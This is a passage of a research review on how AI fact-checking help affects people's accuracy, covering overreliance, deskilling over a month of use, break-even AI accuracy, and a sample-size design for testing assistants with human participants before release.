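In the experiments so far, people judged claims with the AI's help or shortly afterwards, but using AI could also make them worse at judging claims later, without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month to look for this effect. People were about 21 points more accurate after discussing a news item with a chatbot. But their accuracy on new items right after these conversations fell by 15.3 points over the month. This is weak evidence that people lost skill, because their accuracy at the start of each session fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance, and the study had no comparison group without AI. In larger experiments with comparison groups, most of the benefit of AI help disappeared within days, but people did not end up clearly worse than those who had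 no help.

### How the study worked

Participants judged whether headline-image pairs were real or fake. The real pairs were news photographs with their captions, and AI had generated the fake ones. One fake showed the World Economic Forum in Davos, which the caption described as a gathering of the world's wealthiest "to discuss further exploitation of global financial systems".

Each person completed three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Every session had the same stages:

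1. They judged four items alone, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed those four items with a chatbot, for up to nine exchanges each, and judged them again.
3. They judged four new items alone.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and could search the web. Its instructions were similar to those Costello and colleagues used for conversations about conspiracy theories. It tried to persuade people who had judged an item wrongly and reassured those who had judged it correctly.

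Before the study, the researchers tested the AI on 55 items and removed the six it misclassified, so wrong advice is unlikely to explain any later fall in people's accuracy. The chatbot may still have made a few mistakes, since an LLM can answer differently on another day, but people whose first answer was right kept it in 98.7% of conversations. When their first answer was wrong, people changed it in 81.1% of conversations and kept it in the other 19%, which is underreliance. Together with the 21-point gain, these rates imply that people were right roughly 73% of the time alone and 94% of the time with the chatbot.

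### How accuracy changed over the month

The chatbot raised accuracy in every session, by 22.4 points in week 0, 15.3 in week 2 and 26.1 in week 4. The table shows how people's accuracy without it changed. The figures for fake and real items come from the paper's trend estimates, and the last three intervals from its test statistics.

| Unaided judgements | Change from week 0 to week 4 (points) | 95% confidence interval |
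|---|---|---|
| Start of session | −6.8 | −15.3 to +1.7 |
| After the conversations | −15.3 | −24 to −7 |
| After the conversations, fake items | −26 | −37 to −15 |
| After the conversations, real items | −3 | −15 to +9 |

Almost all of the drop in accuracy after the conversations came from fake items. Accuracy on real items did not rise, as it would have if people had simply become more willing to call everything real. Truth discernment fell by about 30 points.

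### Lost skill or a short-lived effect

People made the judgements at the start of a session after two weeks without the study's chatbot. If a month of AI help had made them worse at spotting fakes, their accuracy should have fallen here too. They made the judgements after the conversations within minutes of losing the AI's help. A fall there could mean that they had got used to having their answers checked, or were tired, and would recover by the next session. Rani and colleagues name both as possible causes of the larger fall, and think there was some recovery between sessions.

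The results don't clearly distinguish these possibilities. The interval for the start of the session includes both no change and a loss of 15.3 points. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, and a rough test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.17, so both could reflect a single decline of perhaps 11 points. The first measure also has a weakness, because by week 2 participants knew that the chatbot was about to discuss the same items with them and may have put less effort into their first answers.

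People's unaided performance fell by 15 points from its level after their first conversations with the AI, and by 6.8 points from its level before they had used the AI at all. Public accounts of the study have confused these two measures. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reported the 15-point fall as "compared to before the study started" and left out the 6.8-point figure.

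### Other reasons for the fall

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that did the same three sessions without AI. This makes it hard to know how much of the fall the chatbot caused.

Fatigue or boredom could have contributed. Sessions took about 40 minutes, and the last stage was longer in weeks 2 and 4, when participants also judged two items they had seen before (the analysis excludes those answers). But people were presumably tired at the end of the first session too, so fatigue explains the fall only if it got worse with each session. That is plausible for people doing the same paid task for the third time.

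The items could also have differed in difficulty. The researchers spread 49 items across the three sessions, and their analysis adjusts for differences between people but not between items. A few unusually convincing fakes in week 4 would look like a loss of skill. The paper's test statistics imply about 660 usable judgements after the conversations, or just over three per person in each session, of which only one or two would have been on fakes.

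Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. Losing these people can't by itself have produced the fall, because the analysis follows the same 67 people throughout. But those who stayed may have responded to the chatbot differently from those who left.

A group without AI might even have improved, since Google DeepMind's raters seemed to get better at judging sentences alone with practice. If practice normally helps, the chatbot could have done more than 15.3 points of harm.

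Participants' own accounts are inconclusive. Based on their written answers, the researchers classed 27% as having come to feel that the AI was teaching them and 21% as having grown dependent on it. MIT News reported that about a quarter felt they were improving "even as their performance declined", but the paper reports the decline for all 67 people together, so it's unclear whether that quarter declined. The categories are also loose, since the paper quotes one participant, who admitted to being "fairly passive", as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

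### Studies with a comparison group

Evidence from other tasks makes a short-lived effect more believable. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks including arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Something similar may have happened when Rani and colleagues' participants judged new items alone. But an effect that appears within ten minutes should also have lowered their accuracy in week 0, so it would have had to grow over the month to explain the fall.

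The best evidence on lost skill in fact-checking comes from *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups. One saw an AI's verdict with its sources, another worked through the evidence with a chatbot, and the third read unrelated news. While they had the AI's help, the first two groups each judged about 84% of claims correctly, compared with 59% for the third.

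Ten days later, everyone who returned judged five new claims without the AI. The group that had seen verdicts got 61% right, the chatbot group 59% and the group that had read unrelated news 61%, so the AI had no clear effect on how well people judged new claims. Each comparison is uncertain by about eight points either way, so a small loss is possible but one of 15 points is unlikely. On the original claims, the AI groups were still eight or nine points ahead, probably because they remembered some of the answers. They had used the AI in only one session, and a month of use might have a different effect.

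The one sign of learning came from a fourth group of 321 people, who had checked the original claims themselves using any websites or tools they liked. They judged 77% of the new claims correctly. But the researchers recruited this group later rather than assigning people to it at random, and only 46% returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. When the researchers removed some of the top scorers to allow for the lower return rate, the figure fell to between 63% and 67%, and the group's lead was no longer significant. Some of these participants may also have searched the web during the second test, which would have raised their scores even if their judgement hadn't improved.

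### Asking questions before giving an answer

Rani and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could build people's skill by asking them questions instead of telling them the answer. Valdemar Danry, who also led the study of deceptive explanations, told MIT News that choosing between the two involves "a trade-off between speed and effort".

The chatbot could have taught participants more in the study's conversations. In one conversation reproduced in the paper, a participant thought the Davos item was fake and asked who ran the World Economic Forum, why he had founded it and what it had achieved. The chatbot answered each question but never mentioned the picture or explained how to tell that the item was fake. The participant ended up correct and more confident, but had learned little that would help them spot another fake.

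The researchers had an LLM label the strategies the chatbot used, then compared these with people's accuracy on fake items. When the chatbot had asked guiding questions, people were more accurate afterwards on their own (r = 0.29, p = 0.047), although they were, if anything, less accurate during the conversation (r = −0.18). When the chatbot had asked people how confident they were, they were less accurate afterwards (r = −0.42, p = 0.003).

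These correlations are exploratory. The researchers tested dozens of them, apparently on only 48 cases, so a few would probably look significant by chance. Nobody assigned the strategies at random. Guiding questions correlated most strongly with people's accuracy before the conversations (r = 0.46). Rani and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, but the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. It was told to persuade people who were wrong, and it may have done that mostly by giving them facts.

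In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that asked questions before giving its verdict. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged items that included genuine photographs with false captions. The chatbot asked its users whether the picture fitted the caption, where the claim came from and what the evidence showed. Other groups received links, a written explanation or no help.

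Right afterwards, people who had used the chatbot were more accurate than people without help, but only by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.006). A week later, when nobody had help, the chatbot group's accuracy had dropped by 0.10 points relative to the other group's (p = 0.09). Because the chatbot group had started about 0.07 points ahead, it finished only about 0.03 behind, which is too little to distinguish from no difference, though the paper describes the change as a reversal. Some of the paper's breakdowns show larger drops in India and Singapore, but it includes many breakdowns, and one for the United States points the other way.

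The experiment doesn't show whether asking is better than telling, because no group used a chatbot that gave its verdict immediately. The chatbot was also clumsy, and one participant complained that it "just keeps saying the same thing". A single conversation may also be too little to build a lasting skill. Jaidka and colleagues cite a field experiment in India where even an hour of in-person media-literacy training didn't make people better at identifying misinformation.

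They suggest a chatbot that demonstrates the checks once, then leaves out more of the steps with each new claim, so the user has to supply them. The claims would be spread out over time. None of these studies tested this design.

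## What the experiments share and where they differ

In most of the experiments, AI help made people better at judging claims the AI got right and worse at judging claims it got wrong. Which effect is larger depends on how accurate the AI was and what people would have used without it. Papers can therefore report opposite overall results even when people reacted to the AI in similar ways.

### The results side by side

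The table covers the main experiments that separated claims the AI got right from claims it got wrong. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy, except in rows with an asterisk, which use points on a five-point rating scale. Averages marked "about" were calculated from other figures in the experiment.

| Experiment | AI accuracy | What people saw | Compared with | AI-right claims | AI-wrong claims | Average |
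|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong | ChatGPT's reply | No help | No clear change | −13 (four headlines) | About −2, not significant |
| Si and colleagues | 78% | Explanation | No help | +26 | −14 | +15 |
| Si and colleagues | 78% | Explanation | Passages | +8 | −19 | +1 |
| Si and colleagues | 78% | Contrastive explanation | No help | +12 | +7 | About +10 |
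| *Human-AI Complementarity* | 60.5% | Quotations, explanation and verdict | No help | +15 | About −16 | +2.5 |
| *Human-AI Complementarity* | 60.5% | Quotations | No help | +8 | +2.5 | +6 |
| Kim, Liao and colleagues | 50% | Answers without hedges | No AI | +11 | −32 | About −11 |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | 50% | Answer with links | Answer alone | +6 | +10 | About +8 |
| Rahman and colleagues | About 50% | Single AI adviser | Same people's first answers | +22 | −24 | −1 |
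| Xu and colleagues | 38% | AI's two likeliest answers | No help | +17 | +5 | +10 |
| Danry and colleagues* | About 50% | Verdict and explanation | Verdict alone | +0.22 | −0.50 | About −0.14 |
| He and colleagues* | 80–91% | Chatbot with web search | Same people's first ratings | 0.8–0.9 towards the truth | 0.5–1.0 away from it | Gap in trust widened by about 1.4 |

When people saw a single AI verdict, their accuracy on claims the AI got wrong was 13 to 32 points lower than when they judged unaided. Accuracy on such claims did not fall when people saw quotations, arguments for both sides, two possible answers, or an answer with links. Most of the small rises in those rows could be due to chance.

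### Break-even accuracy

Help raises average accuracy when the gain on AI-right claims outweighs the loss on AI-wrong ones. If the AI's accuracy is p, then:

average effect = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even accuracy:

p* = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

How often the AI has to be right depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If the two are equal, it has to be right more than half the time, and if the loss is three times the gain, more than 75% of the time.

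In the experiment by Si and colleagues, AI explanations are better than no help when the AI is right more than 35% of the time (0.14 ÷ 0.40), but better than reading the passages only when it is right more than about 70% of the time (0.19 ÷ 0.27). Both calculations use the same explanations, but people with passages already did fairly well, so explanations could raise their accuracy less and lower it more.

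The next table gives the formula's estimate of the average effect in each of five comparisons if the AI had been right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time.

| Comparison | Break-even | AI right 60% | AI right 80% | AI right 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: explanation or no help | 35% | +10 | +18 | +24 |
| *Human-AI Complementarity*: full fact-check or no help | 53% | +2 | +8 | +13 |
| Si and colleagues: explanation or passages | 70% | −3 | +3 | +7 |
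| *Human-AI Complementarity*: full fact-check or quotations | 74% | −4 | +2 | +5 |
| Kim, Liao and colleagues: answers without hedges or no AI | 75% | −6 | +2 | +8 |

These figures are rough. The 70% threshold has a margin of error of about 30 points either way, because each group had only 16 people. The 35% threshold could be anywhere from zero to about 54%, even if we count only the uncertainty in the loss. The table also assumes that people would treat a 95% accurate AI the same way they treated a 60% accurate one.

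Other experiments make the higher thresholds more believable. The break-even accuracy fell between about 69% and 75% in all three comparisons: explanations with links, explanations with bare verdicts, and a single adviser with a debate. The alternatives differ, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, an AI that argues for its verdict probably has to be right about three times out of four before it helps people more than a less persuasive alternative would.

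Some forms of help have no useful break-even point. By the estimates in the first table, quotations helped both on claims the AI got right and on claims it got wrong, so they would raise accuracy however often the AI was wrong. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's replies brought no measurable gain on headlines it got right to offset the loss on those it got wrong, so by the formula it would have to be right 100% of the time to break even.

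### Why the headlines disagree

People given ChatGPT's explanations scored 15 points higher than people with no help, one point higher than people given passages and four points lower than ChatGPT alone. Depending on the comparison, a reader could fairly conclude that explanations help, make no difference or leave people scoring lower than if they had copied the AI.

The choice of claims matters just as much. Kim, Liao and colleagues made their AI wrong half the time, which gave them plenty of wrong answers to study but also produced an average loss that an ordinary chatbot would probably not cause. The second table suggests that if people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right 80% of the time, they would have gained slightly. The study by He and colleagues instead used headlines that chatbots could often look up, so its average gain is probably larger than people would get on harder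 claims.

AI accuracy explains only part of the difference. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the estimated gain over no help is 18 percentage points if people react to it as they did in the experiment by Si and colleagues, but only two if they react as they did in the one by Kim, Liao and colleagues. In the first experiment, people without help saw only the claim and got 59% of their answers right. In the second, people without AI could search the web and got about 71% right. An AI adds less for people who can already look things up, and its mistakes lower their accuracy more.

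ChatGPT's low accuracy also only partly explains why its replies failed to help in 2023. Neither its correct "false" verdicts nor the human fact-checks clearly reduced belief in false headlines. Perhaps the people who still believed them were hard to persuade. If so, a more accurate checker would have helped mainly with the true headlines.

### Human–AI teams on other tasks

The same disagreement appears well beyond fact-checking. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and covered tasks from medical diagnosis to image classification.

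On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as they do when judging a claim true or false. Tasks that involved creating something showed a small average gain that was not statistically significant.

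Results varied widely, depending partly on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. When the people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

On average, explanations and stated confidence made no significant difference to how well the human-AI combinations did. This is compatible with the fact-checking results, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average, as they nearly did for the Google DeepMind raters who saw full fact-checks.

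Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found another possible reason. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

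None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. But the pattern matches Jones and colleagues' finding that people learned to discount a misleading AI only if they saw the right answers. People rarely get such feedback in everyday fact-checking, so the less favourable figure is probably the better guide to what happens there.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether seeing an AI's answers helps people. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for 122 questions on which the model was uncertain. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly (p = 0.21). When the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

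The paper calls this overreliance, but people with AI help did no worse than people without it on the questions the AI got wrong, so the result doesn't meet the definition used for the other experiments. Accuracy on those questions also couldn't have fallen much, because people working alone got only 19.3% of them right. People benefited mainly from adopting the AI's correct suggestions, rather than from noticing when it was wrong.

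### Why people accept wrong answers

One explanation for overreliance is that checking takes effort. People in the experiment by Si and colleagues worked much faster with explanations than with passages, and did not slow down when the explanation was wrong. Xu and colleagues found 15 questions that most people answered correctly without help but most got wrong after seeing two wrong suggestions. Eight came from a question set that requires searching the web, and others involved tedious logic. Suggestions helped most with long stories, where people could use a possible answer to work out what to look for, which made checking easier.

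Lack of effort may explain why many people don't check an AI's answers, but it can't fully explain overreliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier research in which higher pay for accuracy reduced overreliance, yet its own raters over-relied on the AI despite a bonus. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers researched every answer but still missed errors and became more confident in the wrong answers.

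Another possible reason is that people take an explanation as a sign that the AI knows the subject. Participants who accepted ChatGPT's mistakes often said its explanation looked convincing, especially when it contained quotations. Danry and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which even poor explanations changed what people believed and did, and their own results for headlines fit this.

When the AI was wrong, a verdict alone lowered the Google DeepMind raters' accuracy by an amount that could have been chance (a coefficient of at most −0.343). A verdict with an explanation and quotations lowered it by more than twice as much (−0.768), but an explanation and quotations without the verdict caused no significant fall. The explanation therefore seems to do most harm by making a wrong verdict more believable. People still pay some attention to its content, since they noticed contradictions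 and, for false headlines, were less convinced by faulty logic.

People may also accept wrong answers because they don't know enough about the subject to spot the errors. Some participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues gave this as their reason for trusting ChatGPT. An experiment discussed by Vaccaro and colleagues offers better evidence, because it used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake or genuine, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own score. With photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. The tasks differed in other ways, and the AI's errors may have been easier to see in the photographs, but the results are what we would expect if knowledge helps people decide when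 to overrule an AI.

Feeling knowledgeable seems to give little protection. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who rated their own knowledge higher were not reliably better at resisting wrong verdicts that came with explanations, though a test of what they actually knew might give a clearer result. The fullest AI output also lowered the accuracy of the practised Google DeepMind raters, so practice was not enough either.

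Some overreliance is also a side effect of a sensible choice. Someone who judges 59% of claims correctly alone would do better by copying an AI that is right 78% of the time, even though they would copy all its mistakes. This reasoning doesn't apply to the Google DeepMind raters, who followed the AI too much on sentences that people judged better alone.

### Whether more accurate AI removes the harm

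Part of the argument that better AI will solve the problem is that an AI that is wrong less often misleads people less often. With the reactions Si and colleagues measured, people using an AI that is right 78% of the time lose about three correct judgements per 100 claims through overreliance. If the AI were right 95% of the time, they would lose fewer than one. They would also gain more from the claims the AI gets right. He and colleagues' chatbots, which were right 80% to 91% of the time, greatly improved people's trust judgements on average.

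However, people may check a more reliable AI less. Jones and colleagues showed that people adjust to an AI's reliability when they get feedback, and Berger and colleagues found similar learning in the few experiments with detailed enough data. None of the experiments in the first table randomly varied how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show how quickly checking declines as errors become rarer.

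Even if people stopped checking the AI's verdicts altogether, the harm would have a limit, because they can lose only the judgements they would have got right alone. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people working alone were right on 49% of the claims the AI got wrong. At that rate, people who copied every verdict from an AI that was right 95% of the time would lose about 2.5 correct judgements per 100 claims, slightly fewer than with the weaker AI. The loss would grow only if people would usually have avoided the AI's remaining mistakes. For example, if people alone would have got 80% of those claims right, they would lose four correct judgements per 100 by copying.

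The evidence suggests that this is unusual. In three of the experiments, people without help did worse on the claims or questions the AI got wrong than on those it got right. But in one set of search questions used by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI wrong on 12 questions, all of which needed only one fact, such as the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The AI did better on questions that required several facts in sequence. So even a strong AI can make mistakes that an ordinary search would avoid.

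The remaining mistakes may also be harder to notice. Self-contradictions helped people reject many of ChatGPT's wrong explanations, and stronger models contradict themselves less. Without those clues, people's accuracy on claims the AI got wrong might have been about 21% instead of 35%, as estimated earlier. The AI would then have to be right 52% of the time, rather than 35%, for its explanations to match no help, and about 80% of the time, rather than 70%, for them to match passages. People would still do better on average with explanations from an AI that was right 90% of the time than with passages or no help.

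People with ChatGPT's explanations rejected 13% of its correct verdicts and accepted 65% of its wrong ones. At those rates, once an AI is right more than about 83% of the time, people make more mistakes by rejecting its correct verdicts than by accepting its wrong ones. Making them more suspicious of every answer would then probably lower their accuracy, even though it would protect them from some of the AI's errors.

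An AI with a high overall score can also be much weaker on some subjects. GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of one set of short factual questions correctly, but was right only 57.8% of the time when judging whether another AI was behaving suspiciously. Newer models would do better, but the gap shows how much one model's accuracy can vary. In fact-checking, an AI is likely to be weakest on very recent news, where it may fall below break-even even if it is well above it on older claims.

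## How to test a fact-checking assistant before release

A developer can test for these harms by randomly assigning people to judge the same claims with no help, with sources alone, or with the full assistant. The hard part is collecting enough of the AI's mistakes, because a good assistant makes few. An affordable test therefore has to show people far more mistakes than they would see in ordinary use, and the developer then has to adjust the results for the higher error rate. On plausible assumptions, the whole test needs about 1,100 people.

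### What a model's own score leaves out

The simplest test of a fact-checker is to give the model some claims and count its correct verdicts. This measures p, the AI's accuracy, but people's accuracy with the AI also depends on how often they accept its correct verdicts and reject its wrong ones. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT's accuracy was the same throughout, but people correctly judged more of the claims it got wrong when they saw arguments for both sides than when they saw one explanation.

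Tests of the model alone can also rank it very differently. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model since replaced, came first on a test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often models answer wrongly instead of declining or admitting ignorance. The second measure is more relevant to overreliance, but neither involves readers.

The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 4.2%, down from 12.2%. If people had caught half of the old errors but none of the new ones, the rate of errors they accepted would have fallen from 6.1% to 4.2%, a drop of about a third, even though the hallucination rate fell by about two-thirds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, opens with seven main findings, on subjects such as hacking ability, resistance to misuse and monitoring. All seven concern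 the model's behaviour or OpenAI's safeguards, and none measures how accurately people judge claims with the model's help. Google DeepMind measured this for its own fact-checker, but with paid raters and not as a release test for a public product.

### Three groups and one set of claims

The no-help group should have every option users would have without the assistant, which normally includes searching the web. The evidence-only group sees the quotations and links the assistant found, but not its verdict or explanation. The third group uses the assistant as the developer plans to release it. Comparing the third group with the first measures the effect of the whole product, and comparing it with the second shows whether the verdict and explanation add anything to the sources.

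All three groups should judge the same claims, because the claims an AI gets wrong are often harder for people too. Before the test, trained fact-checkers decide which claims are true, and the developer runs the assistant on each claim and saves an answer. Everyone in the third group then sees the same answer to a given claim, and the researchers can sort the other groups' judgements by the assistant's verdicts in those answers. Saved answers don't allow conversation, so to test a chatbot live, the developer can run it many times on each claim beforehand and sort the claims by its most common verdict.

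Testers should report results separately for claims the AI judged correctly, claims it judged wrongly and claims it was unsure about, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each group. Otherwise, general scepticism could be mistaken for overreliance on the AI. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, for example, the AI's only mistakes were calling true claims false. With claims like these, an assistant that made people doubt everything would lower their accuracy on the claims it got wrong, even if they ignored its verdicts.

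The balance of true and false claims can also affect people's answers. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence from Bad News, a game in which players practise spreading misinformation to learn to recognise it. The game raised people's ratings of true items when half the items were true, but not when most were false. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that some of the scepticism found in such studies may come from showing people too many false items.

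Political claims also need to be balanced between parties. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles on how people judge news without help. People were about equally good at telling true news from false whether or not it suited their politics, but they were much more sceptical of news that didn't (a difference of 0.78 standard deviations).

### What to record

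Participants should rate how likely each claim is to be true, from 0 to 100, instead of answering yes or no. Researchers can count a rating above 50 as belief when they calculate accuracy and truth discernment, and can use the same rating to measure how confident the participant was. They should also record the time spent on each claim, since an assistant that halves the time without changing accuracy may still be worth having.

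A few weeks later, everyone should judge new claims without the AI. The no-help group has to return too, because practice alone may change people's scores. The researchers also need two sets of claims. Half the participants should judge set A first and set B later, and the other half should do the reverse.

Unless a test swaps the before and after items for about half the participants, an easier second set can look like learning. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) revisited a study in which 1,002 people in India became clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing the game. Everyone in that study had judged one set of headlines before the game and a second set after it. Seabrooke and colleagues used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants, but swapped the sets for about half of them, and found no improvement (p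 = 0.63). The participants in the two studies also differed in other ways, so the headlines may not be the whole explanation.

### Better judgement or more scepticism

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons someone might believe a false claim. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, call them low truth sensitivity, meaning true and false claims look alike to the person, and a low acceptance threshold, meaning the person needs little convincing of anything.

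The calculation starts from the share of true claims a person believes, H, and the share of false claims she believes, F. If z(x) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the curve below it, then:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Applied to the reader in the opening section, this changes the picture slightly:

| | H | F | Truth discernment | d′ | c |
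|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| More sceptical of everything | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Better at telling them apart | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 1.53 | 0.51 |

The sceptical reader's discernment didn't change, but her sensitivity rose. If she had only raised her threshold until she believed 10% of false claims, she would have believed about 31% of true ones instead of the 40% she did believe, and her discernment would have fallen to about 21 points. Truth discernment is easy to understand, but it can change when only scepticism does.

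Average ratings can mislead even more. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) gives an example with a seven-point scale. True news scored an average of 1.00 points higher than false news when people used the whole scale, but 2.18 points higher when equally discerning people gave mostly ones and sevens. A chatbot that only made people give more extreme ratings could therefore seem to double their discernment. This may explain part of the improvement that He and colleagues found on a five-point trust scale, although more extreme ratings alone wouldn't explain why wrong verdicts also moved trust in the wrong direction.

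Higham and colleagues recommend using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. In their example, the measure varied by only 0.019 across different ways of using the rating scale. With yes-or-no answers and equal numbers of true and false claims, it equals ordinary accuracy, which is another reason to collect ratings.

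Studies of the game Bad News show that the choice of measure can change a test's conclusion. Early evaluations concluded that the game protected players because players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. Seabrooke and colleagues describe a reanalysis of the data using ROC curves, which found that in all but two cases players had become more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. Ordinary fact-checks and media-literacy tips also made people more sceptical in Hoes, Aitken and colleagues' *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), and an AI fact-checker could do the same.

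A developer should probably publish both truth discernment and the area under the curve, then look at the threshold if the two measures give different results. Guay and colleagues also advise showing the effects on true and false claims separately. If either believing a false claim or doubting a true one seems worse than the other, researchers should decide how to weight the two errors before they collect data.

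### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose people judge 50% of AI-wrong claims correctly without help and the assistant lowers this to 40%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of judgements each group has to make on AI-wrong claims is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

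The total depends on how often the AI is wrong in the test:

| Share of test claims the AI gets wrong | Judgements per group | People per group, at 20 claims each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,700 | 385 |
| 10% | 3,850 | 193 |
| 50% | 770 | 39 |

Using claims the AI gets wrong for half the test cuts the number of judgements needed by nine-tenths. These figures are still too low, because they treat every judgement as independent. Someone who trusts the AI will tend to follow it on many claims, so ten judgements from one person contain less information than one judgement from each of ten people. If each person judges m AI-wrong claims, and any two of their answers have a correlation of r, researchers should multiply the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten such claims per person and a correlation of 0.1, 385 judgements become about 730.

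### Why the claims are a sample too

The developer wants to know about all the mistakes the assistant will make, not just those in the test. Some wrong answers fool nearly everyone and others almost nobody, so testing more people on the same mistakes doesn't show how they would respond to different ones. This limit applies to the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment.

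As a rough calculation, if accuracy falls by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between claims, the standard error of the estimated fall must be about 3.6 points or less to keep 80% power. The choice of claims alone contributes 15 ÷ √k to that standard error, where k is the number of test claims that the AI gets wrong.

| AI-wrong claims in the test | People needed per group, judging ten of them each |
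|---|---|
| 17 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 20 | About 625 |
| 40 | About 131 |

These figures include the correction for repeated judgements. A developer won't know the standard deviation in advance, so they should estimate it in a pilot. Still, doubling the number of claims from 20 to 40 reduces the number of people needed per group by almost 500. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 items, but for reaction-time experiments, which are a different kind of experiment. The 131 people here would make about 1,310 judgements on claims the AI gets wrong.

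The analysis also has to allow for variation among people and among claims. Guay and colleagues note that researchers often do this by calculating standard errors that group answers by person and by headline. With few claims, even these standard errors can be too small.

If the AI is wrong about 5% of claims, fact-checkers would have to check about 800 claims to find 40 mistakes. Choosing claims from subjects where the AI is weak, such as breaking news, would be quicker, but those mistakes may be unusually easy or hard to notice.

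### Correcting for the extra mistakes

When half the AI's answers in a test are wrong, the average effect is misleading. Researchers have to estimate the effect for each kind of claim, then weight each estimate by how common that kind is in ordinary use.

Suppose an assistant raises people's accuracy by 10 points on claims it judges correctly, but lowers it by 15 points on claims it gets wrong and by 5 points on claims it rates as unsure. If these three types make up 45%, 45% and 10% of a test, people do 2.75 points worse on average with the assistant. If the real shares are 85%, 5% and 10%, they do 7.25 points better. To calculate discernment, the researchers reweight true and false claims separately before subtracting.

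The real shares have to come from a random sample of users' questions that people have checked. With 500 questions and an error rate of 5%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 7%. Across that range, the average in this example moves by only half a point either way, but the number of judgements lost to AI mistakes more than doubles, from 0.45 to 1.05 per 100 claims.

Reweighting also assumes that people treat a mistake the same way whether mistakes are common or rare, which may not be true. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 people checked an article with a browser extension that offered AI verdicts, and one stopped using the verdicts for the rest of the session after a single wrong one. Participants who see ten wrong verdicts out of twenty may become much warier than ordinary users. The test would then understate both the harm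 from wrong verdicts and the benefit of correct ones.

A fourth group can measure this. Its members use the full assistant on 20 claims, and the AI gets only one wrong. The researchers vary which mistake each person sees and where it comes in the series. The no-help group can serve as the baseline again, because its members never see the AI's answers. On the earlier assumptions, the fourth group needs about 690 people, bringing the total to about 1,100 with the three groups of 131. If people in this group accept mistakes more often than people in the group that saw many, the developer should use the fourth group's results.

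### What people check when they can choose

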